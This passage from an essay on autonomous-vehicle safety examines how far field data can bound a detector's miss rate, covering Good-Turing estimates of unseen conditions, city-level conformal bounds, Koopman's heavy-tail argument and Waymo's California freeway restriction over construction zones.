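Both calculations depend on how the engineers define a type. If nobody records clothing, a pedestrian in a reflective jacket never counts as a new type. If the engineers record so much detail that every encounter is unique, N₁ equals n and the estimate is 100%. Before they look at the data, they should therefore fix definitions that are detailed enough to separate conditions that could affect the detector differently.

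The encounters must also be independent. The three Waymo cars that entered one closure on Highway 101 in November count as one observation. Treating them as three would move that closure out of the "seen once" group and make the estimate too low. The method would have missed the San Francisco power cut, because a dark signal was already a familiar type.

Adding a new city changes the distribution of encounters. Suppose the new city accounts for 30% of encounters, and 2% of its encounters are of types that never occurred in the old city. The unseen share is then 0.7 × 0.12% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.68%, almost six times the original estimate of 0.12%. No one could have estimated the 2% from the old city's records. Similarly, data collected from May to September can't show how often vehicles will encounter snowploughs in winter.

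### Treating each city as one observation

To allow for new places, engineers can compare whole cities. For each city, they predict the detector's miss rate from the known rate in each cell and the city's mix of conditions, then subtract the prediction from the rate they measure there. The difference, the city's *excess*, includes the effects of local clothing, road markings and anything else in the trial that the cells leave out.

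Suppose the largest excess in 19 cities is 1.4 percentage points. If the next city is exchangeable with those 19, its excess is at most 1.4 points with probability at least 95% (19/20), by the earlier conformal method applied to cities instead of encounters. Adding this to the four-cell bound of 3.85% gives 5.25%. The engineers shouldn't also add the 0.34% for unseen conditions, since that would count some of the same misses twice.

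A thousand images from each of 19 cities count as only 19 observations, and few companies have data from that many cities. Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Fifteen cities would support a probability of 15/16, or 94%. Potter lists only five markets with freeway service, and five would support a probability of 83%. Dividing a city into districts doesn't help much, because the districts share a climate, a power company and a police force.

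The 95% applies to one new city. The chance that 10 new cities all stay within the largest excess of the 19 is only 19/29, or 66%, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of 190 cities. The 95% is also an average over the sets of 19 cities that the engineers might have drawn. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that more than a tenth of all cities have a larger excess than any the engineers found. To be 95% confident that at most one city in 20 does, they need a sample of 59.

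The method also does not limit the miss rate in the exceptional city. If that rate could be 100%, the bound on the average miss rate across future cities is 0.95 × 5.25% + 0.05 × 100% = 10.0%.

With 500 encounters and a miss rate near 3%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 0.8 points. The 95% guarantee still holds for a new city measured in the same way, but a claim about that city's true miss rate needs an extra margin.

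Exchangeability is hard to defend if a company enters the easiest cities first. It could instead launch in a random order from a list of candidates, which would make the cities on that list exchangeable by design, though it might then start in a difficult one. Random ordering doesn't account for changes that affect every city at once. If all 19 trials took place in summer, the calculation doesn't cover winter, and trials during one mild winter don't cover a severe one. A major software update also makes the old measurements doubtful in every city.

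### The heavy-tail argument

Companies usually improve a self-driving car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the fault and driving on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that this process may never make the car safe enough if surprises have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very many different types each occur very rarely.

The table shows invented fleets that all start with one surprise per 10,000 miles. Each surprise leads to a perfect fix for its type.

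| Types of surprise | Average gap after 1 million miles | After 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 types, each once per 100,000 miles | 220 million miles | Practically no surprises left |
| 100,000 types, each once per billion miles | 10,010 miles | 11,050 miles |
| The same 100,000 types, but each fix covers 1,000 of them | 27,200 miles | Practically no surprises left |

In the second row, the company finds and fixes about 100 surprises in the first million miles but hardly improves. Halving the rate would take 693 million miles. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the same problem, attributes the difficulty to the number of dimensions. A world with many varying features has exponentially many unusual combinations, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

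One reply is that tails are bounded. The essay gives the example of an insurance company, which can't lose more than the value of everything it insures. Similarly, a miss rate can't exceed 100%. These bounds limit the harm from a single event, but repeated fixing is slow because there are so many types of event, and the bounds don't reduce that number.

The table's third row contains a stronger reply. Koopman himself expects it to help if engineers generalise from what they observe to whole classes of unusual situations. The railway tests did this for obstacles by using cubes of different sizes. How much it helps depends on whether a fix covers its whole class, and Waymo's June update for freeway construction zones evidently didn't cover every such zone.

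A car can also respond safely to something it doesn't recognise. Koopman argues that cars must be able to detect that they are facing a surprise. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero", provided that companies get serious about how well it works. The San Francisco power cut supports that condition, since human help works well when surprises affect one car at a time but poorly when they affect hundreds.

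The heavy tail makes it harder to reduce risk than to measure it. In the second row, a million miles produce about 100 surprises, nearly all of different types. Good-Turing estimation then correctly puts the rate of surprises of unseen types at 100 per million miles. As long as the world stayed the same, the company would know how often its cars would encounter surprises, but not what those surprises would be.

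### A provisional bound or a judgement

Supporters of a numerical bound can point out that driving records include the effects of omitted conditions, even those nobody has identified. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that record includes any unexpected conditions its cars encountered. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, argues that companies must prove safety and uses probabilistic risk assessment, supported by software that searches for edge cases. Kodiak's page is promotional, but the method has an advantage. If a stated bound of 5.25% is wrong, monitoring can show it, whereas "acceptably safe" is much harder to refute.

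In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), Koopman questions a standard definition of a safety case because it refers to "a given operating environment", while real environments change and their definitions are incomplete. On this view, treating the next city as exchangeable with the last 19 is a judgement, so the resulting 95% figure can look more objective than it is.

Total risk can fall while some of it moves to other people, as Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. In the case of closed freeway lanes, for example, the DMV restricted Waymo because of the danger to construction workers, despite the company's overall record and the fact that nobody had been hurt. The fleet's average crash rate could have stayed within a set bound the whole time.

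The two positions are compatible if the claim is limited. Field data can support a bound for the same software in the same cities over the next few months, if engineers count each cluster of incidents once and withdraw the bound when the software, season or service area changes. For a new city, the bound depends on an assumption that the data can't test in advance, so the company has to argue for that assumption and start with a small fleet or with drivers on board. Waymo says it similarly validates each new area before driverless service and then monitors performance.

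Once an omitted condition is discovered, engineers can declare and test it like any other. Before Waymo returns to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones. Under the zero-failure formula given earlier, the test would need 299 independent closures with no entries to show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1% of closures. Sending 299 cars past the same row of cones would count as only one closure.
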